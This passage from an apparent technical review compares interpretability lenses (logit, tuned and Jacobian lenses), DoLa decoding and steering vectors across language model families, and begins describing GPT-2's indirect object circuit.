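*Semantic Gravity Wells* interprets the flat part as showing that the model has not yet "decided" on a token. The readings don't support such a strong claim, because a token can rise far in the lens's ranking while its probability stays close to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the example of a twelve-layer model that reads "A B C A B". The token C might enter the lens's top 20 at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end, so a plot of its probability could look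 flat for much of that time. The token might also be present in coordinates that the lens can't read. *Semantic Gravity Wells* checks that the lens reproduces the model's output at the last layer, but a lens would pass this check even if its readings at the middle layers were badly wrong.

The same caution applies to comparisons with GPT-2 XL. It converged early when measured by rank, but the probabilities from the same model could rise much later. The Kimi-Audio result is stronger evidence of a difference because its score also depends on rank, and the final prediction never reached the top three before layer 19.

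### DoLa and the steering study

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", is a method built on the logit lens for making a model's answers more factual without retraining it. It is based on the assumption that correct facts gain probability in the later layers, so the change in probability between an early layer and the last one should be a better guide to the correct answer than the final probabilities alone.

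Each time the model predicts a token, DoLa applies the lens to a set of candidate layers and chooses the one whose reading differs most from the final distribution. It discards tokens whose final probability is far below that of the leading token. Each remaining token gets the score:

- score = log(final probability / early probability)

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4. At the early layer, the lens gives them 0.25 and 0.04. DoLa selects "Canberra" because its probability has grown tenfold, while that of "Sydney" has only doubled. But if the early layer gives both cities the same tiny probability, dividing by it doesn't change their order, and DoLa selects "Sydney". DoLa therefore needs an early layer where the lens already distinguishes between the answers.

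DoLa's developers tested it only on the first generation of Llama models. In *Steering off Course*, da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten models from seven families. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions, and FACTOR, which asks a model to pick the correct continuation of a news text.

DoLa's original evaluation contained a mistake. An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Ordinary log-probabilities are never above zero, so an extra token can't raise the total. But DoLa's scores were all positive, and its developers added them up without first converting them to probabilities. This favored longer answers, and on TruthfulQA the longest answer is often the right one.

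Da Silva and colleagues showed the effect of the flawed scoring without using DoLa. They made Llama 7B's ordinary final scores positive and added 20 to each, which raised the share of the total score that went to correct answers from 0.41 to 0.62. DoLa also reached 0.62 when they scored it in the original way. With proper probabilities, DoLa reached 0.52, which is still a substantial gain but only about half the gain under the flawed scoring.

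The table gives their corrected results without and then with DoLa. "Top answer" is the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model prefers the correct option, and "correct share" is the measure in the previous paragraph.

| Model | TruthfulQA, top answer | TruthfulQA, correct share | FACTOR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51% → 48% |
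| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76% → 76% |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 76% → 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 67% → 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 69% → 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 85% → 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82% → 82% |

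DoLa helped Llama 7B on both tests and Pythia on one. For the other models it made little difference or did harm, even though the table uses the best settings found for each model. (The result for Qwen 2 7B is less certain, because the paper's appendix gives a lower starting score, 0.355, which would turn the small loss on the top answer into a small gain.)

To find out why, Da Silva and colleagues used the lens to follow the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. In most models, both stayed low, then began to rise at the same layer. DoLa has nothing useful to contrast when an early layer puts almost no probability on either answer, as in the second version of the Canberra example.

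This explanation is incomplete, because the plots show the same joint start in Llama 7B and Pythia, the two models that DoLa did help. How late the rise comes may matter more, and Da Silva and colleagues also connect the poor results with a late spike. They suspected that the spike came from a second stage of training on higher-quality text, which many developers have recently added. They tested this in OLMo, whose developers have published copies of the model from different points in training. The late spike had already appeared after 100 billion tokens, less than 4% of the way through the first stage, and the second stage made no significant difference. They acknowledge that results from one model can't settle the question.

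They also compared the models' designs, including the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size and type of attention, but found no pattern that explained the results. In the early layers of Gemma 2 9B, the clearest outlier, the lens gave one token a probability of nearly 1. Da Silva and colleagues point out that Google trained this model to imitate a larger one, which might explain this. The token may also just be the input, as in BLOOM and OPT, since Gemma 2 has tied embeddings too, but the probability alone doesn't show which token it was.

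A further measurement didn't rely on the unembedding. If r is the vector in the stream and h is what an attention or MLP sub-block adds to it, they defined:

- apathy(r, h) = (1 + cosine similarity of r and h) × (length of r − length of h)

The value is high when the stream is much longer than the addition and the two point the same way, so that the addition hardly changes the stream's direction. For a stream of length 5 and an addition of length 1 in the same direction, the value is 2 × 4 = 8. If the addition is as long as the stream, the value is 0. The value stayed low for more layers in some models than in others, and it seemed to start rising at about the layer where the top token did. This suggests that the timing of the lens's readings reflects a real property of each model, though the evidence is a visual match between curves.

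### Steering vectors that the lens can't read

The rest of *Steering off Course* covers two methods that grew out of activation patching. Both are meant to condense a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a single vector. To make a function vector, researchers give the model prompts with ten examples of the task and average each attention head's output. They then add up the averages from the heads that do most to restore the right answer when patched into a prompt with scrambled examples. Adding this sum to the residual stream should make the model do the task without any examples. A task vector is simply the whole residual stream vector at one layer, taken from a prompt with examples and put in place of the vector in a prompt without them.

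Da Silva and colleagues tested these methods on 11 tasks in up to 36 models from 14 families. They counted how often the vector gave at least 90% of the accuracy that the model reached with five examples in the prompt. Function vectors met this threshold in 20% of model-task combinations with the original settings, and in 52% after an extensive search over the layer, the vector's strength and the number of heads. For task vectors the figure was 35%.

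The number of heads needed varied especially widely. GPT-J 6B, the model studied most in the original work on function vectors, has 448 heads. On the capitals task, two of them were nearly enough to reach its best performance. In Mistral v0.3 7B, the vector for the same task had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. At least on this task, the idea that a few heads carry a task did not extend from GPT-J to Mistral.

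*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared function vectors with the logit lens in six models from three families. In a base Llama model, steering with the vector for the capitals task produced the right answer 88% of the time, while the lens scored 0.056 at finding the right answers. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, but the lens showed answers only from about layer 28. In 14 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the lens detected almost nothing.

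These results can both be true. A vector added at layer 5 can affect all the later layers, and it could cause them to look up a capital without containing the name of any city. The lens skips those layers, so it would show no answer because the model hasn't computed one yet.

The study tested whether the answers might be present in different coordinates. It rescaled and shifted each coordinate to match the final layer, and 13 of the 14 gaps remained. But this correction adjusts each coordinate separately, so it can't reliably undo a rotation like the one in the three-word example, which mixes coordinates. A simple change of scale therefore probably doesn't explain the gaps, but a rotation might.

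### Languages and scripts

Researchers have also used the lens to study which language a multilingual model works in. For example, if a model is translating from French into Japanese and the lens shows English words in the middle layers, the model might be translating into English first.

The lens can only return items from the vocabulary, though. If a middle-layer vector represents the idea of a cat without belonging to any language, the lens still returns a word. When most of the training text is English, the English word may have the closest direction. The lens could therefore return English words whether or not the model translates through English. A model trained mainly on Japanese might give Japanese words at the same point, but that wouldn't prove it took different steps.

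*The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses the lens to study how models choose between scripts. Many languages with their own script can also be written in Latin letters. The study could read fragments of these romanized words in the last ten layers, so it analyzed only those layers. It treats the readings as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct evidence of cause. It also warns that the lens can be badly calibrated, especially in early layers.

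The model may produce romanized fragments before the logit lens can make them readable. Testing whether the model needs them would require an intervention, such as removing the Latin-script direction and checking whether the output in the other script gets worse.

### Patterns that several families share

Some patterns recur across model families. The late rise appears in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, in both audio models, and in many of the models that Da Silva and colleagues tested. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports the same gap between early steering and late readability in all three of its families. The lens itself could produce some of this similarity. In any model, the vectors have to fit the unembedding by the last layer, so readings should generally improve towards the end even if the models take different steps to get there.

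*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) looked for a more specific pattern shared by five models: Llama 3 8B, its instruction-tuned version, Vicuna 13B and two Mistral models. It used a version of the lens with a trained correction for each layer to record the layer after which a model's top answer no longer changed, and tested whether this layer came later when the answer was wrong.

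Across models and datasets, 97% of the correlations were positive, so wrong answers tended to settle later. The effect was usually small. 80% of the correlations were below 0.3, and even a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. The models are also less varied than their number suggests, because Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama and two of the others are versions of Llama 3 8B. The consistent direction is some evidence of a shared tendency in the Llama and Mistral families, but the study didn't include GPT-2 or any of the models on which the plain lens fails outright.

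## Whether a failed lens means a different computation

The logit lens can return nonsense from the middle of a model for two reasons. The middle layer may already contain the prediction, but in coordinates that the unembedding can't decode. Or the model may not have computed the prediction yet. Only the second reason would mean that the model computes its prediction later than GPT-2 does.

A single lens reading isn't enough to determine whether a model computes its answer differently or only represents it in a rotated form. In the rotated three-word model, the lens read the middle vector (−1, 2) as "dog" only because of the rotation, and the final vector was (3, 0), or "cat". Another model could have the same middle vector because it favours "dog" at that point. Its later layers might then look up the right answer and add (4, −2), which also gives (3, 0), so the lens would return the same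 readings for both models.

In the rotated model, one fixed rotation recovers the middle layer's prediction for every text. In the other model, the later layers add something different for each text, so a fixed correction works much less well. Researchers can therefore fit one simple correction per layer and check whether it gives sensible readings on new texts. If it does, different coordinates plausibly explain the original failure.

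### The tuned lens, step by step

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens on this idea. Instead of setting the later layers' contribution to zero, the tuned lens assumes that they add a constant vector b_l, which it learns separately for each layer:

- LogitLens(h_l + b_l)

Adding an offset b is enough when the later layers make the same correction for every text. In the earlier example, b = (1, −1) turns the middle vector (1, 1.5) into (2, 0.5), so the lens gives "cat" instead of "dog". An offset could also cancel a constant like the one in GPT-Neo's embeddings, if that constant is still in the residual stream at layer l.

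A constant can't undo a rotation, because a rotation moves different vectors in different directions. The tuned lens therefore also multiplies the vector by a learned matrix A_l:

- TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

In the rotated model, the matrix that turns (x, y) into (y, −x) restores the original vector:

- A(−1, 2) + (0, 0) = (2, 1)

In GPT-2 small, A_l has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000. A new unembedding would have 38.6 million entries per layer. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new unembedding took considerably more training and often gave worse predictions.

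At the start of training, A_l leaves every vector unchanged and b_l is zero, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. The model's own weights stay fixed. The training program runs the full model on a text to get its final distribution at each position, then adjusts A_l and b_l to reduce the average of:

- KL(final distribution || TunedLens(h_l))

Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The lens is trained to match the model's final distribution rather than the actual next word, so training doesn't reward it for learning things about language that the model hasn't learned, but does reward it for imitating the later layers. This is a problem when researchers want to know what the middle layer itself contains.

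### What the correction recovers

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family that Belrose and colleagues tested, including GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia. (Perplexity measures how poorly a distribution predicts the actual text. A value of 20 is equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.) In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave plausible ones much earlier. The tuned lens was also much less biased towards particular tokens than the logit lens.

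For GPT-Neo, Belrose and colleagues kept the model's last layer in both lenses, so the tuned lens didn't have to reproduce whatever that layer does. For BLOOM 560M, they tested the lenses with and without the last layer. The tuned lens did better than the logit lens in both cases, so the improvement doesn't depend on keeping that layer.

The most useful result for comparing models comes from prompts whose examples contain wrong answers. Researchers couldn't study these prompts in BLOOM or GPT-Neo with the logit lens. Using the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found that predictions from early layers were less affected by the wrong answers in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models too. On SICK, a language-understanding test, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

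This result is hard to explain as the lens having learned to predict the final output, because the final output on these prompts was no better than chance. The early layers must have contained information about the right answer. So at least one finding that had seemed impossible to reproduce in these models did carry over once the lens was corrected, which is some evidence that the original lens failed because it read the layers in the wrong coordinates.

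The choice of lens can reverse a result within one model. Belrose and colleagues measured when in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer to each test question, and how many layers the trained model needed to settle on it. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation between these measures was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens. A researcher using the logit lens would conclude that the test questions learned later need fewer layers, while one using the tuned lens would conclude that they need more. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tests.

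### Drift and outlier dimensions

Belrose and colleagues also looked for direct signs that the coordinates change. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they computed a covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies across texts and which coordinates vary together. These matrices should be similar if the coordinates keep the same roles and scale throughout the network.

At first, two coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison because they vary far more than the rest. Researchers call such coordinates outlier or "rogue" dimensions. They can distort the logit lens because normalization divides the whole vector by its spread, so one huge value shrinks all the others. If the last layers remove that value before the model's own normalization, the lens scales the other values very differently than the model does.

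With the two outliers removed, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. Belrose and colleagues call this gradual change representational drift. In many models, the last layer's matrix also differed sharply from the ones before it. Drift alone doesn't show whether the coordinates have changed, because a layer that computes something new would also change the covariance.

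A stronger test is to apply the correction fitted to one layer to another layer. Belrose and colleagues call the resulting increase in prediction error the transfer penalty. In Pythia 12B, the penalty was low for nearby layers and grew with distance. Corrections transferred best between layers whose coordinates varied in similar ways, with a correlation of −0.78 between transfer penalty and covariance similarity. They transferred worse from layers with the outliers to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

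In a forum discussion, one commenter objected that readings can improve from layer to layer without the model keeping a prediction and revising it. An image model might detect lines first, then circles, then faces. Separate classifiers fitted to each layer would become more accurate in later layers, even though nothing in the early layers resembles a prediction of "face". The commenter would be more convinced if one lens worked for every layer. The low penalties between nearby layers partly support this, but they aren't zero.

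Corrections also transfer from a model to its fine-tuned version. Belrose and colleagues fitted a tuned lens to LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On chat data, the lens did about as well as one fitted to Vicuna. On general text, the divergence from the final output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves the coordinates mostly intact, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of models that share no weights, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA.

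### Testing whether the lens uses what the model uses

A lens could give good predictions by relying on information the model doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens. They removed a direction by setting the vector's component along it to its average over many texts. They first found the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found.

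They then removed the same directions inside the model and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tested whether altering a vector inside the model changed the lens's prediction and the model's output in the same way. The test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the part of the vector along the ten most important directions with the matching part from another text. The two changes were more alike in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

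These experiments are good evidence that the lens relies on information the model needs, but they can't show that the information was already a prediction. If a middle layer contains only "France" and later layers turn this into "Paris", removing "France" would change both the model's output and the output of a lens that had learned to associate "France" with "Paris". Both experiments also used small Pythia models, so they don't cover GPT-Neo or BLOOM, where the plain lens fails badly.

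### Whether the trained map does the model's work

The France example could happen with a trained lens. A matrix can map any set of linearly independent vectors to any targets, and the residual stream of GPT-2 small can contain up to 768 such vectors, more than the number of countries. Training could therefore produce an A_l that turns "France" into "Paris" before the model has looked up the capital, if doing so helps match the final output.

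The lens can do only limited computation. It processes one position at a time, so it can't retrieve a name from earlier in the text. It also can't implement a rule such as "choose this word if exactly one of two clues is present", because it is a linear map and the effects of the two clues add up.

But even in the three-word model, training would make the lens go beyond what the middle layer had computed. Suppose the later layers undo the rotation and then always add (1, −1). The best tuned lens undoes the rotation and learns b = (1, −1), so it returns the model's final prediction, (3, 0), when the middle layer had only reached (2, 1).

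Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found both kinds of problem in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one prompt, the model reached the answer "red" by way of "Mars". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. "Mars" sometimes appeared lower in the lens's list, but predictions of the final answer took the top places.

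In the first third of the network, the matrix A_l had almost no effect. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the offset b_l, the tuned lens gave nearly the same output as the logit lens. The tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens in those layers came from b_l, which was the same for every text.

This weakens the evidence from perplexity. A lens that has learned to assign high probability to common words such as "the" will score better than one that returns rare fragments, even if neither extracts a prediction from the vector. A fairer test would first fit the offset alone and then measure how much adding the matrix improves the score. The result with wrong examples doesn't have this weakness, because a constant offset can't pick out the right answer to each question.

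### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues also introduced a lens that measures how a very small change to a middle vector would change the vectors at the end of the network. This lens isn't trained to match the final prediction. The effects it measures form a matrix called a Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is how much coordinate i of the final vector changes per unit change in coordinate j of the middle vector.

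The effects differ from text to text, so the lens uses an average. It also includes effects on later positions, because a vector may influence words that come well after the next one. If t is the position of the middle vector and t′ is the same or a later position, then:

- J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over many texts and all pairs t, t′
- JacobianLens(h_l) = LayerNorm[J_l h_l] W_U

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. They measured the effect on the vector just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise. They computed each Jacobian by backpropagation, the method used to find gradients in training. This takes one backward pass per coordinate of the stream, so GPT-2 small would need 768 passes for each text.

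If J_l is the identity matrix, then J_l h_l equals h_l, and the formula becomes the logit lens. When the input to a layer changes slightly at one position, the residual connection carries that change to the output unaltered, and the change also affects what the layer adds. The logit lens keeps only the change carried by the residual connection. In the last few layers there is little left to add, so the two lenses agree there.

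The rotated model whose later layers always add (1, −1) shows how the three lenses differ.

| | Vector sent to the unembedding | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (−1, 2) | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Jacobian lens | (2, 1) | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Tuned lens after ideal training | (3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Model's final output | (3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The Jacobian lens undoes the rotation but leaves out the constant, because a small change in the middle vector does not change the constant. In this model, that gives exactly the reading we want.

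The same property is a weakness when the constant is a correction necessary for an accurate reading. In the earlier example, the model's last layer always removes an extra (0, 5), so the Jacobian is the identity matrix and the Jacobian lens gives "dog", just like the logit lens. By this reasoning, the Jacobian lens shouldn't fix readings that fail because of a shared offset like GPT-Neo's, though none of the replications below tested it on GPT-Neo.

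Averaging can also hide differences between texts. If a layer turns a direction one way in half the texts and the opposite way in the other half, the average may be close to zero. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by sorting each layer's vectors into eight clusters and computing a separate average Jacobian for each.

### What Anthropic's researchers claim for it

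Gurnee and colleagues claim that the lens finds concepts a model is ready to output, whether or not it outputs them next. On the "Mars" prompt, this lens gave "color" in the earlier middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but in the first 58% of the network it gave only fragments such as "vah".

They then compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that was in neither the text nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and larger on multilingual prompts and poetry. The tuned lens came last, and on two of the sets it recovered almost none of the concepts.

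The Jacobian lens's directions also influenced the model more. On multi-step facts, erasing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as erasing either other lens's direction for that concept. Swapping one concept for another also changed the answer more often with the Jacobian lens's directions.

Through most of the network, however, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's own next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't see this as a defect, because they didn't design the lens for that purpose. None of the lenses gave meaningful readings in the first third of the network, so even a corrected lens leaves a large part of the model unexplained.

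Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggests that the Jacobian lens skips ahead less than the tuned lens because it measures the effect of tiny changes. The tuned lens is a fitted map, so it learns what usually appears at the end when "basketball" is present in the middle layers, including associations that the later layers work out. On his account, a tiny change to "basketball" is too small to set off that further processing. His explanation appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited.

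This argument is limited because the Jacobian still passes through the later layers. If one of those layers is already turning "France" into "Paris", slightly strengthening "France" in its input may slightly strengthen "Paris" in its output. Averaging over unrelated texts should weaken this effect but may not eliminate it.

Much of the Jacobian lens's advantage may also come from including later positions. Nanda notes that versions restricted to a single position only mildly outperformed the logit lens in Anthropic's tests. This would make sense if a middle-layer vector carries information about words further ahead, and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cites earlier evidence that one vector can do so for tokens several positions later. So a word that appears only under the Jacobian lens may already have been in readable coordinates, but not as a candidate for the next token.

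### Replications in Qwen and Gemma

Nanda and two junior researchers fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, using 25 texts of 128 tokens. They skipped the first four tokens of each text because the vectors there were unusually long.

They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and on prompts with typos. Swapping the concept the model was about to name had a weak effect in the expected direction. They did not reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the experiment or to Qwen being a weaker model.

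The experiment on multi-step facts also seemed to work at first, because swapping the intermediate concept, such as a country, changed the model's answer. But swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the facts were too easy and that pairs like "France" and "Paris" have related directions, so changing one also affects the other. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that Qwen reached these answers in two steps.

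*JLence*, an independent reproduction run on a single Mac, covers smaller models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. In one test, the correct answer was the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The table gives the rank of "Paris" among all tokens, where 0 is the top.

| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens in the middle layers | Logit lens still noisy until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2–4 at layers 7–13 | 173–7,962 | about layer 22 |
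| Qwen2.5 7B | 11–61 at layers 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 | about layer 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 89 at layers 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 | about layer 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 at layer 25 | 4,000–150,000 | layer 31 |

The Jacobian lens suggests that information pointing to "Paris" was present in these models much earlier than the logit lens showed. Someone using only the logit lens would probably have concluded that the models find the answer late. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, "France" reached the top at layer 6, just before "Paris" rose, which fits a two-step process. This is only one prompt, though, and "Paris" is also the final answer, so some of its early appearance may come from the lookup in later layers.

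*JLence* also used a broader measure, counting how often each lens's top token matched the model's final one. The Jacobian lens did less well on this measure in the smallest Qwen model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, where the logit lens equalled or beat it in the middle layers. In the 7B model, the Jacobian lens matched the final token 10.7% of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. In Gemma 2 9B, the Jacobian lens also did better in the middle layers, but the logit lens did better near the end. These results also differ from those in Claude, where the Jacobian lens was the worse next-token predictor through most of the network.

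A Hugging Face community article, *J-Space* (2026), gives an example from another Gemma model, the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and as the top token from layer 22 to 24. The logit lens didn't show "spider" until after layer 26.

The interventions transferred less well than the readings. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for Spanish with the one for French in Claude, the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage but could still continue the passage in Spanish. *JLence* found that the same kind of swap in Gemma 2 9B made the continuation French as well. Swapping France for China also changed Gemma's answer for Germany's capital to Beijing. The lens may find a readable direction in both models even though changing that direction has much wider effects in Gemma. Differences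 in model size and experimental details could also explain the discrepancy.

### The Jacobian lens in GPT-2

The Jacobian lens seems to do badly in GPT-2, where the logit lens first succeeded. In a 2026 forum post, a self-described beginner compared the two lenses on 60 prompts and recorded how highly each ranked the model's own top prediction. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens did better at the remaining layer by one rank (220 versus 221).

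In GPT-2 small, the median rank stayed between 1 and 43 under the logit lens, but under the Jacobian lens it was in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two layers.

The author fitted the lens to only 30 texts, compared with about 1,000 in Anthropic's work. Refitting it to 150 texts changed little. The small sample probably isn't the main problem, because Gurnee and colleagues found that ten texts were enough to beat both other lenses in Claude, and Nanda used 25. GPT-2 could still need more texts if its Jacobians vary more from text to text.

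A coding mistake is also possible, especially since the author used AI to write all the code. Two checks make a basic error less likely. Setting J_l to the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed effects of small changes matched the effects of actually making them. But these checks don't show that the program averaged the Jacobians sensibly.

The choice of texts and positions made a big difference. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each text improved the average of the median ranks in the early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 brought it to 408. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they left out early positions in Claude, so GPT-2's early positions seem to distort the average in a way that Claude's don't. Even with the best setting, the logit lens performed better at every layer.

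The main test was also the wrong one for this lens because it measured next-token prediction, at which the Jacobian lens did worst even in Claude. The post didn't test the main claim about the lens, that it finds intermediate concepts such as "Mars".

A second test was closer to the lens's purpose. The author measured how well each lens at layer 9 of GPT-2 small predicted tokens one to five positions ahead. The Jacobian lens did worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, so it typically gave the right token a probability several thousand times lower. In GPT-2 medium the gap was smaller at every distance, between 5 and 7.3 nats, although the author describes it as widening with model size. It widened only as the predicted token got further away.

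GPT-2's built-in bias towards common tokens like "the" improves the scores of any lens that uses its final normalization and unembedding. Subtracting this bias worsened the logit lens's median rank in the first layer from 43 to 910, so much of its apparent success there came from favouring common tokens. The Jacobian lens's median rank rose from 2,759 to 40,992. This is worse than the roughly 25,000 expected from random guessing in a vocabulary of 50,257, so something must have been pushing the right tokens down.

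One possible cause is a large constant component in GPT-2's residual stream, which the Jacobian lens can't remove because it has no offset. GPT-2 does have a few outlier dimensions with very large values, and they had already produced a misleading result in another test. With all but the largest 1% of the matrix's entries set to zero, the Jacobian lens seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers, but it returned only nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas. The surviving entries mostly came from two of the outlier dimensions. The post doesn't test whether removing the constant component would repair the lens.

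For now, the GPT-2 result is best treated as a warning from one unreplicated experiment. It doesn't show whether GPT-2's size or its design is responsible. The tie in Qwen2.5 1.5B suggests that size may play a part, but the experiment didn't include GPT-2 XL, which is about as large as that model. The result also suggests that a method can work in GPT-2 and fail in newer models, or the reverse.

### From readings to mechanisms

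If the plain lens works in one model and fails in another, but a corrected lens gives similar readings in both, the best explanation is that the models hold similar information in different coordinates. The experiment with wrong examples in BLOOM and GPT-Neo fits this pattern. The explanation is better supported if the correction is simple, if it also works on texts unlike those used to fit it, and if an offset alone can't produce the same improvement.

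If the corrected lens fails as well, we can conclude much less. The model may not have computed the answer yet, or it may have stored it at another position or in a form that no linear map can read. The lens can also fail because the vocabulary has no single token for the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the Jacobian lens, like the other two, works mainly at the level of single tokens. Nanda gives the example of a model that splits numbers into digits. Such a model could have a direction for twenty-two but no single token for a lens to display.

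A lens that displays single tokens can make similar computations in two models look different. Nanda's group found that a lens on Qwen showed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does it mean" when the model processed puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. The English phrase takes several tokens, so if GPT-2 had a similar internal signal for ambiguity, a lens would have to display it as some other word, or might miss it altogether.

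Interventions can show whether a model uses what the lens finds. *J-Space* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. If the same swap worked in another model, and the effect didn't come from swapping the answer directly, there would be good reason to think both models use the animal as an intermediate step.

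That still wouldn't show that they find the animal or count its legs in the same way. Nanda distinguishes between the variables a model stores and the algorithm that computes them, and he expects the Jacobian lens to reveal mostly variables. Two models computing (3 + 4) × 2 might both contain "seven" at the same depth, but one could have added the numbers while the other recalled the sum from training. To find out how each model got "seven", researchers have to trace the attention heads and MLPs that produced it.

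## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 and other models

Wang and colleagues did this kind of tracing for the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Researchers call the task indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. *MIB* describes it as one of the most studied tasks in mechanistic interpretability, so it is a good case for testing whether a circuit transfers.

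A person could find the answer by listing the names (Mary, John, John), crossing out any name that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 attention heads.

### How the circuit completes the sentence

The circuit first detects that "John" occurs twice. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads detect the repetition indirectly. A previous-token head has already recorded at "went" that the token before it was "John", so the induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went". This would normally make "went" more likely as the next token, but here the circuit uses the induction heads' output to detect that "John" is repeated and locate its first occurrence.

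At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and collect this information. Their output changes the queries of three name-mover heads, which copy whichever name they attend to. The name movers then attend less to both occurrences of "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

Two negative name movers instead lower the score of the names they attend to, which in this sentence makes the model less confident in the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this is a form of hedging, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The circuit also includes eight backup name movers, which normally don't copy "Mary" to the output but start to when the ordinary name movers are missing.

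Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that tests one connection at a time. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". They took one head's output from the second run and let it affect only the final logits, holding the other attention heads at their original values. If this reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", that head was contributing to the preference directly.

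This picked out heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as name movers (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0). Patching the connections into their queries identified the S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and the next step identified the heads that detect the repetition. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues took the vector for a name after the first MLP and calculated what each head would write if it attended only to that name. For the name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

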